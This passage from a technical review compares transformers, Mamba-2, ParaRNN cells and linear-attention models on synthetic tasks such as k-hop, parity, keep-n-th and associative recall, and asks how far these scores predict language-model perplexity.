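The row for 2 still refers to the occurrence at position 4, because no token has followed the 2 at position 7 yet. When the model reads the 4 at position 8, the row for 4 contains the answers for one, two and three hops, which are 3, 2 and 1.

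The model then has to update one row. Position 8 now follows the latest 2, so the row for 2 becomes 4, 3, 2, which is the new token followed by the first two answers the model just read. In general, the row for the previous token becomes the current token followed by the first k−1 entries of the current token's row. If a token immediately repeats, find(i) is $i$ itself, so all the answers and all the entries in the row are that token.

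The table has $k|V|$ entries, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length. For 16 hops over four letters, it has 64 entries with five possible values each, which fit into five 32-bit numbers. With the vocabulary of about $N/k$ that the lower bound assumes, the table would have about $N$ entries and save no memory compared with storing the whole sequence.

A single layer can maintain this table if its update can be any function of the old state and the token. The update copies entries from one row to another. This is a linear operation, but a single state-space layer with diagonal multipliers can't do it because it never mixes the components of its state. A model built from such layers could in principle use one layer per hop instead, with each layer storing one column of the table and receiving the answers for one fewer hop from the layer below.

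### The same chain in the opposite order

In k-hop, the first lookup uses the most recent part of the sequence, and each later lookup goes further back. A recurrent model therefore has to store everything before it can compute which parts it will need. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, instead study a chain that runs in reading order. The sequence starts with a number, followed by the tables of K functions in the order the model has to apply them.

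A program that reads this sequence once has to remember only the current value, its position in the table and the next value. In principle, one nonlinear recurrent layer can do the same. A state-space model needs more layers, because the multipliers and inputs in each layer can't depend on that layer's own state. Zubić and colleagues give a construction with K + 1 layers, each storing one number. Suppose the sequence is 2, then the table 3 1 2, then the table 3 2 1. The first layer stores the 2 and lets through only the second entry of the first table, which is 1. The second layer stores this 1 and lets through only the first entry of the next table, which is 3. The third layer stores the 3, which is the answer. With a single function, this is index lookup with the number first, for which two layers were also enough.

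They also prove that a state-space model can't solve k-hop with many fewer layers. To compose $L + 3$ functions with $L$ layers, it needs a state size $d$ and precision $p$ such that $d^2p$ is at least of order $n/L^3$, where $n$ is the number of entries per table. Writing extra tokens after the whole input doesn't remove this limit. But if the model can write one token after each input token, a single layer is enough, because the written token passes the state back in as input.

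Hybrid models have a related weakness. Many consist of blocks with one full attention layer and several recurrent ones. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, analyze a single block on function composition with the query at the end, as in k-hop. The block's size must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$ to compose even two functions over $n$ values. Attention can perform the first lookup, but the second needs another search through the sequence, and the recurrent layers have only their small states to work from.

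They propose a block that stores, for each token, which earlier tokens received its highest attention scores. Later layers can then follow these links several times, from a token to its predecessors and on to theirs. A block that follows up to $m$ links can compose $m$ functions at a fixed width and depth, but must grow with $n$ to compose $m + 1$. In training, single blocks with $m$ from 1 to 4 reached nearly perfect accuracy on up to $m$ functions and struggled with more. The existing hybrid designs they tested struggled with more than one function.

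### What trained transformers did

To see what transformers learn in training, Sanford and colleagues trained them on a mixture of k-hop tasks with k from 0 to 16. The first token of each sequence gives k, and the next 99 are random letters from a vocabulary of four, with no letter appearing twice in a row. The models had four heads and a width of 128, and trained for 100,000 steps on new sequences. Sanford and colleagues scored only positions where the correct answer isn't blank, because large values of k produce many blanks, which would inflate the scores.

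| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest k learned with small error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Each additional layer doubled the number of hops the models could follow, as the doubling construction predicts. The two-layer model solved 1-hop but had an error of at least 10% on every other task. The three-layer model had an error of at most 1% on one and two hops, and a much higher error on longer chains. This matches plain doubling, which needs four layers for three hops. With six layers, the models reached the largest k in the experiment, so the pattern may continue for larger k.

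Width could partly replace depth. Models with eight heads and a width of 256 did about as well as narrower models with one more layer, but they were much larger. A wide four-layer model had 3.2 million parameters, while a narrow five-layer model had 1.0 million. When the training set had only 1,000 or 3,000 sequences, the deeper models generalized better.

Sanford and colleagues also examined which positions the heads attended to. In the six-layer model, on one 16-hop sequence, a head in the first layer attended to the previous token and one in the second layer to the one-hop position. Heads in layers 3 to 6 attended to the positions one, two, three and eight hops back, whereas the construction would use one, two, four and eight. The model had therefore learned something close to pointer doubling, at least on that sequence. On the 4-hop task, the four-layer model also built its answer from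 one-hop and two-hop positions.

The experiment uses an easier setting than the theory in two ways. The width of 128 is larger than the sequence length of 100, so a model could copy much of the sequence into one vector and do some of the work in its feedforward layers. The small vocabulary also keeps the chains short. With four letters and no immediate repeats, a letter last occurred four positions back on average, so each hop moves back about three positions and 16 hops move back about 48. Sanford and colleagues trained no recurrent models. At these settings, their lower bound would not constrain such models, and the table described above would need only about 150 bits.

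*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) used a harder version, with 32 hops in 256 tokens drawn from four letters. Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, did clearly better than ordinary shallow ones, although the result comes from one training run. On a counting task, extra loops didn't help the models extrapolate to longer sequences, so the benefit seems specific to repeated lookups.

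### Facts learned in training, a different k-hop task

Researchers also use "k-hop" for questions that combine facts a model learned during training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model had to answer without writing the intermediate steps. The facts are the same throughout, so the model must store them in its weights, whereas in the task of Sanford and colleagues each sequence contains new pairs that the model must find in its input.

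Yao and colleagues placed the people in five groups, and each relation linked a person to someone in the next group. The training data included every fact and a random selection of questions, and the test used questions the model hadn't seen. They looked for the smallest number of training questions that gave more than 80% accuracy:

| Dataset | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
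| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

The 2-hop numbers are the smallest tested, and the others are the first that succeeded on a coarse scale, so the true minimum may be lower. The jump from failure to success was sharp. On the larger dataset, the 4-hop model scored 6.3% with a million questions and 100% with two million.

The model needed so much training data mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations multiplies with each hop, not because of the number of hops itself. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of the 4-hop questions, the model learned the task with 20,000 questions instead of two million. Training on easier questions first also reduced the data needed considerably, while mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped only a little.

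The required number of layers also grew in proportion to k, not log k. Yao and colleagues found that the intermediate people appeared one after another in successive layers of the trained models, and they proved a lower bound that suggests this growth may be unavoidable for transformers. Pointer doubling needs every link of the chain to be in the sequence, so that each position can work out its own next step in parallel. When the facts are in the weights, the sequence has no position for Robert, and the model can't start on his next link until it has worked out that he is Jennifer's instructor. To skip ahead, it would have to store a separate shortcut for each person and pair of relations, which with 20 relations means 400 shortcuts per person instead of 20 facts.

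## One experiment on all four tasks, and what its settings decided

Most of the scores so far come from separate studies, each with its own models, sequence lengths and training budgets. The synthetic experiment in ParaRNN, the Apple study, comes closest to a direct comparison because Danieli and colleagues tested the same one-layer models on all four tasks. But they changed some settings between tasks, and several of those settings determined the scores.

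### The set-up and the scores

The four models are a transformer, Mamba-2, ParaGRU and ParaLSTM. ParaGRU and ParaLSTM are the versions of the GRU and LSTM that Danieli and colleagues can train in parallel. These two have diagonal state matrices, so a state of 64 numbers behaves like 64 one-number cells running side by side.

Each model has a single attention or recurrent layer between an embedding layer and an output layer, with a width of 64 and four heads. Every sequence has 100 tokens. Danieli and colleagues trained on 10,000 random sequences for up to 3,000 passes, with a starting learning rate of 0.0005, and tested on 100,000 new sequences. The table gives the best of three runs, with the number of parameters in brackets:

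| Model | Keep-5th, 128 tokens | Parity | MQAR, 2 pairs, 128 tokens | 1-hop, 10 tokens | 2-hop, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% (48,100) | 53% (31,800) | 100% (48,100) | 82% (32,800) | 78% (32,200) |
| Mamba-2 | 1% (30,100) | 52% (14,100) | 100% (38,400) | 100% (23,300) | 98% (22,700) |
| ParaGRU | 100% (19,800) | 100% (3,800) | 100% (32,700) | 100% (17,600) | 100% (17,000) |
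| ParaLSTM | 100% (20,000) | 100% (4,000) | 100% (32,800) | 100% (17,700) | 100% (17,100) |
| One token at random | 0.8% | 50% | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |

Only the two nonlinear networks score perfectly in every column, and they have fewer parameters than the other models. Danieli and colleagues conclude that the results "highlight the key role of nonlinearities in boosting expressivity".

That conclusion does not follow directly, because the models differed in more than whether their state update is nonlinear. For parity and keep-n-th, Danieli and colleagues used only the mixer of each recurrent model, without convolution, normalization or gate. For MQAR and k-hop they kept the whole block, because none of the three recurrent models could solve those tasks without it. The transformer had position signals in every task, while the recurrent models had them only in keep-n-th.

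### Parity and the limit on the recurrent weights

The parity results best support the paper's interpretation. A model can't reach 100% on new 100-bit strings by memorizing, and Mamba-2 did barely better than guessing. But Grazzi and colleagues showed that linear models also learn parity once their multipliers can reach −1. Mamba-2 lacks this sign flip, and a nonlinear update is only one way to add it.

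A nonlinear update doesn't guarantee the flip either. Danieli and colleagues normally limit the size of the recurrent weights in ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, and they set the limit to 0.9 in the synthetic tasks. They removed it for parity because it hurt the cells' ability to solve the task.

A short calculation for the GRU shows why. Let $f(h)$ be the state after the cell reads a 1 in state $h$. As in the swap derivation, $f$ has to turn $p$ into $q$ and $q$ into $p$, so its average slope between the two values is −1. Suppose that $\phi$ is tanh and that no recurrent weight is larger than $w$ in size, with $w \le 1$. Then the slope of a one-number GRU satisfies

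$$f'(h) \;\ge\; (1-z)(1-2wz) - wz \;\ge\; -w$$

where $z$ is the value of the update gate. Each flip therefore shrinks the gap between "even" and "odd" to at most $w$ times its previous size. A random 100-bit string contains about 50 ones, and with $w = 0.9$ at most half a percent of the gap is left after 50 flips. The GRU solution worked out earlier avoids this with a recurrent weight of −5.

In their large language models, Danieli and colleagues set the limit to 0.5 to keep the state from overflowing on long sequences. With that limit, less than a thousandth of the gap would remain after ten ones. They compare the limit to the range of 0 to 1 for Mamba's multipliers, and it has a similar effect on parity. The cell that scored 100% was less constrained than the cells in their language models.

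The transformer's 53% has a different cause. Chiang and Cholak's exact solution needs two layers, and this model has one. More layers would probably not have helped, since Ebrahimi and colleagues couldn't train six-layer transformers on 20-bit strings.

### Recall and lookup with the full block

Every model scored 100% on MQAR, so this column can't show an advantage for nonlinear updates. With two pairs, a model has to remember 14 bits of values. Larger versions of the task can also fail to separate recurrent models. In *Voltic* (2026), seven two-layer models with width 128 all averaged above 99.8% over lists of 16 and 64 pairs.

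Without the full block, ParaGRU and ParaLSTM couldn't recall even two pairs, although they are nonlinear. A likely reason is that their state matrices are diagonal, so each cell updates its one-number state using only the current token and its own previous state. When a value arrives, that state has to identify the key that came before it while still holding anything stored earlier. The short convolution avoids this problem by combining each token with the tokens just before it.

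Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured how much the convolution contributes. They trained one-layer linear recurrent models with a state of 1,024 numbers on lists of 32 pairs and switched one part on or off at a time. With the same training settings for all models, the convolution raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 52% to 98% and Mamba-2's from 15% to 59%. A model that returns a random value from the list scores about 7%.

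The form of the recurrence mattered much less with the convolution. Boesch and Wee compared RWKV-7's recurrence, which can erase the content stored under one key, with a version that can't. Without the convolution, the two recurrences scored 65% and 39%, and with it they scored 99% and 96%. At width 128, every model solved every setting.

The transformer's 100% on MQAR is unexpected, because attention normally needs two layers for this task. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that one-layer attention models failed at MQAR and that making them wider didn't help. But the list here has only two pairs, so it always fills the first four positions. Four heads can each fetch one of those tokens by position, and the rest of the model then only has to pick one of two values. This method needs more heads as the list grows, so the transformer probably wouldn't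 reach 100% on longer lists.

In k-hop, the transformer's scores of 82% and 78% also reflect its single layer. Two layers are enough for 1-hop. The proofs don't rule out a solution with one layer and four heads at length 100, and the model learned a partial one. These scores are little evidence about nonlinear recurrence, since attention has no recurrent state.

The small vocabularies made k-hop easy for the recurrent models. The lookup table described in the k-hop section has only ten entries for two hops over five tokens. Huang and colleagues point out that Mamba can also solve 1-hop over a small vocabulary by letting its memory fade. Each token recurs after $|V|$ steps on average, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so the entry that matters is usually recent and outweighs the older ones. With ten tokens, about one gap in 200 is longer than 50 steps.

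To test longer memory, Huang and colleagues made a harder version of 1-hop. In three quarters of their 100-token sequences, one special token occurs exactly twice, once in the first tenth and once in the last tenth. The model has to remember the token that followed its first occurrence for about 80 steps or more, while overwriting what it stored for the other tokens. The ParaRNN experiment drew random sequences, which rarely require this.

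The remaining evidence in favor of nonlinearity is that the nonlinear networks scored 100% on 2-hop, compared with 98% for Mamba-2. Danieli and colleagues report only the best run for each model, so the two-point gap could be variation between runs.

### Why Mamba-2 failed at keep-n-th

The largest gap in the table between a linear and a nonlinear recurrent model is on keep-5th, where Mamba-2 scored 1%. That score conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues described earlier, since their proof covers Mamba-2's recurrence and Mamba with positions scored 100% in their experiment. ParaRNN's lead author, Danieli, also co-authored Huang's work.

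Both experiments used the bare recurrence, n = 5, 128 tokens and position signals. Otherwise they differed in many ways:

| Setting | Mamba experiment | Mamba-2 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | One for each state component | One for a whole block of the state |
| Sequence length | 50 | 100 |
| Width | 32 | 64 |
| Training sequences | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight updates | Up to 3.75 million | Up to 1.9 million |
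| Starting learning rate | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| Reported score | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
| Accuracy | 100% | 1% |

With so many differences, the two scores can't show which one caused the failure. Some candidates are more plausible than others, though.

The learning rate was 60 times lower in the second experiment. The optimizer, a variant of Adam, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At a rate of 0.0005, it needs at least 80,000 updates to reach a weight of 40, as in the worked example for keep-n-th. The run allowed more than 20 times as many, which was enough to reach the solution, but a low rate can still leave a model stuck at a poor one.

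The smaller training set could have led Mamba-2 to memorize the answers. The answers to 10,000 sequences amount to 70,000 bits, and the model's 30,100 parameters were more than enough to store them. A model that memorizes its training answers guesses on new sequences and scores about 1%. Accuracy on the training set would show whether this happened, but Danieli and colleagues report only test accuracy.

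The longer sequences also make the task harder to learn, because the model has to keep the fifth token for 95 steps instead of 45. Huang and colleagues' smallest Mamba model already fell to 22% at length 50.

The switch to Mamba-2 could also matter. A block with a single multiplier has to keep or erase all its components together. The solution doesn't need separate multipliers, but if there are many, some may start close to a useful value.

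ParaGRU and ParaLSTM learned keep-5th from the same 10,000 sequences, at the same length and learning rate, so these nonlinear cells are easier to train on the task than Mamba-2 under this protocol. The difference is in learnability, since a proof shows that Mamba-2 can represent the solution. Training Mamba-2 with the settings of the first experiment, and then changing one setting at a time, would identify the cause.

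### When the key-value pairs move

In the usual MQAR data, the pairs always come first. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, tested whether Mamba relies on this. They trained a Mamba model with 130 million parameters on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 20,000. In one data set the pairs stood at the start, in another they stood together at the end of the first half, and in a third they were scattered over the first half. They then tested each trained model on all three kinds of data and counted a sequence as correct only if every answer was right:

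| Placement in testing | Trained with pairs at the start | Trained with pairs before the middle | Trained with scattered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| Before the middle | 15.4% | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| Scattered | 22.4% | 54.1% | 81.0% |

The model trained on the usual layout was almost perfect on that layout and mostly failed when the pairs moved. A transformer of similar size, trained with the pairs at the start, still scored about 94% on both other layouts.

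In a further test, You and colleagues put the same key in four parts of the first half, each time with a different value. The model trained with pairs at the start mostly returned the value from the first quarter, and the model trained with pairs before the middle mostly returned one from the last quarter. The models had therefore learned to use a pair's position as well as its key.

You and colleagues also found a shortcut in longer keys. A model trained on one-token keys with two-token values scored 99.9% when the keys had two tokens, so it could answer from the last key token alone. To test whether training on two-token keys removes the shortcut, they added pairs whose keys shared their second token with a real key. The accuracy of Mamba trained on two-token keys fell from 99.98% to 66%, while the transformer stayed at 99.99%. A model that uses only the second token is right about half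 the time, because each query has two candidates.

Quadrupling the state size raised accuracy on scattered pairs from 81% to 97% when the model had also trained on scattered pairs. When the model had trained with pairs at the start and was tested with pairs before the middle, accuracy rose only from 15% to 36%. Lack of memory therefore explains some of the errors with scattered pairs but few of the errors with pairs that moved between training and testing.

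Mamba's shortcut on MQAR seems to lie in when the model writes to its state. A model that scores 99.7% on the usual layout must still match keys with values, since position alone doesn't determine which value belongs to a query. Koren et al. also found key-value tables in the states of trained Mamba models. This evidence supports a narrower claim than that of You et al., who conclude that Mamba's success on MQAR comes partly from such shortcuts rather than from genuine recall.

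They suggest that the shortcut is specific to Mamba, because two other models, Hyena and RWKV, showed no clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar layouts. But both models scored below 5% on scattered pairs, even after training on them, and when the pairs moved, so their scores were too low to show much of a gap.

The ParaRNN experiment also placed its pairs at the start, so its 100% scores on MQAR apply only to that layout. The one-layer transformer could no longer use its positional trick if the two pairs could appear anywhere.

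### Learning speed, starting weights and lucky runs

On recall tasks, accuracy often stays low for a long time and then rises abruptly, so a score depends on when training stops. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) compared versions of attention, including one that reuses the queries of one head as the keys of another. Accuracy stayed low for about 1,500 steps in all of them, then crossed 90% at an average of 1,632, 1,867 and 2,171 steps, and ended between 90% and 95%. Stopping at 1,750 steps would have made the fastest version look far better than the others, although they differ mainly in how quickly they learn.

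The learning rate can have the same effect. At a rate of 0.002, the version with reused queries scored 3.9% in one setting where its competitor scored 93.7%. At a rate of 0.0007 and with twice as many steps, the versions differed by at most 2.6 points at small widths.

The two pairs in the ParaRNN experiment keep the memory demand low, but a shorter list doesn't always make learning easier. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), transformers first learned an imperfect solution to a recall task and later learned the perfect one, but with four pairs, none of the three runs reached the perfect solution.

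For state-space models, the initial weights determine how much a model can learn from distant tokens. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) analyzes this for a linear recurrence. Training changes the weights according to what the state still contains. If a token has already faded from the state when training begins, the error signal contains no information about it, and training cannot directly restore it.

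This could explain why length matters so much in keep-n-th. With a multiplier of 0.95 at the start of training, about 10% of the fifth token remains after 45 steps, and less than 1% after 95. Some researchers therefore choose starting weights that favor long memory. *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026) does this for MQAR and also trains in four stages, from 128 tokens with 32 pairs up to 1,024 tokens with 256 pairs.

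Boesch and Wee show how much the order of training examples can matter. They gave models only four pairs, followed by many distracting tokens and one query. Recurrent models that had handled 32 pairs in the earlier test scored about 2%, no better than guessing, even on the shortest sequences of 64 tokens. A two-layer attention model solved the task. The same recurrent model reached 100% when Boesch and Wee gradually increased the distance between the list and the query during training, so its state had been large enough for the task.

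Their runs either succeeded or failed, with little in between. One run in ten succeeded without the gradual training, and seven in ten succeeded with it. The best of three runs is a poor guide to reliability on such a task. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the best of three is perfect 27% of the time; at 70%, it is perfect 97% of the time. Two models with very different success rates can therefore get the same score in a table of best runs, and a model that can learn the task can score near chance.

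### A checklist for reading a score

These cases suggest what to look up before comparing two scores on a synthetic task. The middle column gives the values in the ParaRNN experiment:

| Setting | ParaRNN experiment | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 tokens in training and testing | Does the model still answer correctly at other lengths? |
| Vocabulary | 2 to 128 tokens | How far back does the model have to look, and could it reserve a dimension for each token? |
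| Pairs | 2 | How many bits must the state hold, and what does a random listed value score? |
| Placement | Pairs always first | Do the pairs ever move? |
| Depth | One layer | Does the known solution need more? |
| Extra parts | None for two tasks, convolution and gate for the others | Does the score describe the recurrence or the whole layer? |
| Training | 10,000 sequences, one starting learning rate | Did each model get a learning rate that suits it? |
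| Runs | Best of three | How many runs succeeded, and what was the average? |

Depth can make a comparison between models unfair. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, recurrent models gain from width and attention models from depth, so a one-layer test favors the recurrent models.

*The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. In its design, later tokens attend to the same layer's outputs at earlier positions instead of its inputs, so a token can build on a lookup that an earlier token has already made. On a set of synthetic tasks, one layer of this design did better than one ordinary transformer layer on all tasks but one, and the ordinary layer didn't do well on any. Both keep a vector for every token, so the difference comes from how many steps of computation fit into one layer.

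More layers can also make a task harder to learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a task that needs one intricate attention pattern. A one-layer model could learn this task, but models with 8 or 12 layers couldn't within 10,000 steps. On a second task, which requires applying a rule repeatedly, one layer was too few and each increase in depth improved the result.

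The way researchers select runs can also decide a ranking. *Naju* (2026) introduces a state-space model that sets erasing and writing separately, and compares it with others on MQAR. Each model's score is the best of four runs, each with a different learning rate. At the largest size, Naju scored 94.7%, Mamba-2 90.9% and Mamba 79.8%. With only one run per learning rate, a better rate can't be distinguished from a luckier start, so the 3.8-point gap between Naju and Mamba-2 may be partly chance. The order of the two models also changed on other memory tests in the study, which involved scattered information and overwriting.

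## Whether the scores predict performance on real language

Researchers run synthetic tasks mostly to choose between language model designs, so a score is useful if the models that do well on the task also predict text better. The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

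Of the four tasks, only associative recall has a well-documented connection to text.

### Recall in the Pile

Arora and colleagues trained language models with different sequence mixers on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then looked for the kinds of token that the gated convolution models predicted less well than the attention models.

Nobody has labeled which tokens in ordinary text require recall, so they used a simple rule. A token counts as a recall token if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that already occurred earlier in the same text, and if the pair occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. If a text mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" qualifies. The frequency limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorize in training. The rule selected 6.4% of all tokens. These are the perplexities of the models with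 about 360 million parameters:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

On recall tokens, the gated convolutions had at least about twice the perplexity of attention. On all other tokens, the models were within 4% of attention, and RWKV was slightly better.

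To find how much of the overall loss gap comes from recall tokens, Arora and colleagues multiplied the gap on these tokens by their share of the text and divided by the overall gap. For a Hyena model with 158 million parameters, the loss on recall tokens was 1.61, compared with 0.77 for attention. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text, so this difference of 0.84 contributed 0.054 to the overall gap, which was 0.052. Recall tokens therefore explain all of the gap for this model. On average, they explained 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention.

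Making the Hyena model larger didn't remove its weakness on recall tokens. With 1.4 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 3.43 on those tokens, while an attention model with 70 million parameters had 2.41.

### Attention only at repeated tokens

The analysis locates the gap but doesn't prove that a missing lookup causes it. Arora and colleagues tested this by adding three attention layers to BaseConv, their minimal gated convolution, and switching the attention off at most positions. In the main version, attention worked only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. At the second "Tim", for example, the model could look up the first mention and predict "Rice". In a control version, attention worked at randomly chosen positions. With about 360 million parameters, the perplexities were:

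| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| BaseConv, attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv, attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| BaseConv, attention at all positions | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Attention at repeated tokens lowered the loss on recall tokens from 1.79 to 0.86. Pure attention had a loss of 0.69, so the change closed 85% of the gap. Attention at random positions didn't help at this size. In models with about 160 million parameters, it closed about a third of the gap, compared with 84% for attention at repeated tokens. Part of the benefit can therefore come from attention anywhere, but most of it depends on attention where a lookup is possible.

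The rule also switches attention on for tokens that aren't recall tokens, because common words repeat too. A more selective version learned where to use attention, up to a limit of 256 positions per text. It still closed 72% of the gap on recall tokens.

When the three layers applied attention at all positions, BaseConv outperformed the pure attention model, mostly because it predicted the other tokens better. Convolution and attention therefore complement each other in ways that the rule doesn't capture. Arora and colleagues also point out that text often requires looser matches than an exact repeated pair, such as recognizing a synonym.

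The results agree with the MQAR experiments, in which a little attention also helped BaseConv. The synthetic task therefore identified a part that these models lack and that matters for text. This doesn't mean that a few more points on MQAR will bring a predictable gain in perplexity.

### Perfect synthetic scores and worse perplexity

The ParaRNN study is the clearest case where the synthetic ranking and the language ranking disagree. ParaGRU and ParaLSTM were perfect on all the synthetic tasks, while Mamba-2 failed at parity and keep-5th. Danieli and colleagues also trained the same four kinds of model on SlimPajama, another large text collection, at four sizes. Larger models received more training text, up to 138 billion tokens. The perplexities were:

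| Model | 400 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 |
| ParaLSTM | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 |
| ParaGRU | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 |

Mamba-2 was best at every size. The transformer beat both nonlinear networks at the two smaller sizes and fell behind them at the two larger ones. Because the ranking changed with size, one set of synthetic scores can't predict it at every size.

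At seven billion parameters, Mamba-2 also scored highest on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage. With ten examples in the prompt, it scored 69.8%, compared with 65.9% for ParaGRU, 63.0% for the transformer and 62.5% for ParaLSTM. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options, all four models scored between 23% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the results don't show which is better.

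The mismatch has several possible causes. Ordinary text may rarely require the repeated flips that parity tests. The language versions of ParaGRU and ParaLSTM also had the stricter weight limit that keeps them from tracking parity for long. All four models tied on MQAR, the task with the best evidence for a link to text. Finally, the language models differed in more than the recurrence. At seven billion parameters, Mamba-2 had 64 layers and the others had 32.

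Another possibility is that perplexity is the wrong measure. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that Mamba-like models often reach a low perplexity early in training by memorizing quickly, yet do poorly on complex reasoning. Danieli and colleagues set out to show that nonlinear recurrent networks can train at this scale and stay competitive. Their results support that, but they don't support using the synthetic scores to pick the best language model.

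### Recall in newer linear models

The gated convolutions of 2023 had large gaps on recall tokens. In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the analysis with newer models of about 340 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared softmax attention with DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, gated linear attention, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which combines DeltaNet's updates with a separate decay for each memory channel.

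By the same rule, only 1.7% of tokens were recall tokens. The text and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, explain part of the difference from 6.4%. On a subset of the Pile with an older tokenizer, the share was 4.3%. The table gives the loss of softmax attention and how much higher or lower the others were:

| Model | Other tokens | Recall tokens, pair seen less than 512 tokens ago | Recall tokens, pair seen at least 512 tokens ago |
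|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 2.39 | 0.77 | 1.45 |
| DeltaNet | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.46 |
| Gated linear attention | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| KDA | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.33 |

The linear models still have a specific weakness at recall, especially over long distances, but recall no longer explains most of the overall gap. DeltaNet's loss is 0.18 higher on recall tokens on average, but these are so few that they contribute only 0.003 to its gap, while the other tokens contribute 0.039. Recall tokens therefore explain about 7% of DeltaNet's gap, compared with the 2023 average of 82%. KDA predicts text slightly better than softmax attention overall despite its weaker recall, so a recall test can reveal a weakness that does not show up in average perplexity.

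Linear models fall furthest behind softmax attention when the text repeats the token that came just before the answer. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare tokens that occurred a second time at least 512 tokens after the first. The linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than softmax attention's when the same token preceded both occurrences, but only 0.02 to 0.20 higher when the preceding tokens differed.

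Question-answering tests can hide this difference. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the correct answer in each document with random words and checked whether the model returned the replacement. With the usual question, softmax attention did so in 16.4% of cases and KDA in 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. MQAR resembles the second kind of prompt, since its query repeats the key exactly.

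### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a linear attention layer with a state of $S$ numbers learns to recall about $S/32$ pairs in MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Changing the width from 32 to 512 at a fixed state size made little difference. Each layer of their language models has a state of 131,072 numbers, and a single layer with a state of that size recalled more than 3,000 pairs in the test described earlier. The language models were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, which could contain at most 2,048 pairs, so the size of the state doesn't explain the models' weak recall.

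The result was the same on a copying test. The models read a passage of 2,048 tokens and then predicted each token of an identical copy. The softmax model was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. With passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, no better than when it hadn't seen the passage. After further training on copying, the same model with the same state scored 99.8% at that length, but its accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

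MQAR therefore shows what a model can learn when recall is the only goal. Training on ordinary text gives it less reason to learn recall, because so few tokens need it. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this explanation with two milder changes to the training:

- **Sentence repetition.** They copied passages, averaging 64 tokens, to later places in the same text until about 10% of the tokens were copies. This raised the share of recall tokens from 1.7% to 2.9%.
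- **Extra weight for distant context.** They compared the probability a model gave to each token with the full text and with a window of at most 512 tokens. If the full text made the correct token more than 2.7 times as likely, that token counted for up to five times as much in the loss.

They applied the changes in the last fifth of training, or throughout it for one KDA model. Neither change altered the model's size or the amount of training text. The table shows average accuracy on two tests of extracting facts from documents and four question-answering tests, and average perplexity on two text-prediction tests:

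| Model | Extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard training | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, both changes in the last fifth | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both changes throughout | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention, standard training | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax attention, both changes in the last fifth | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

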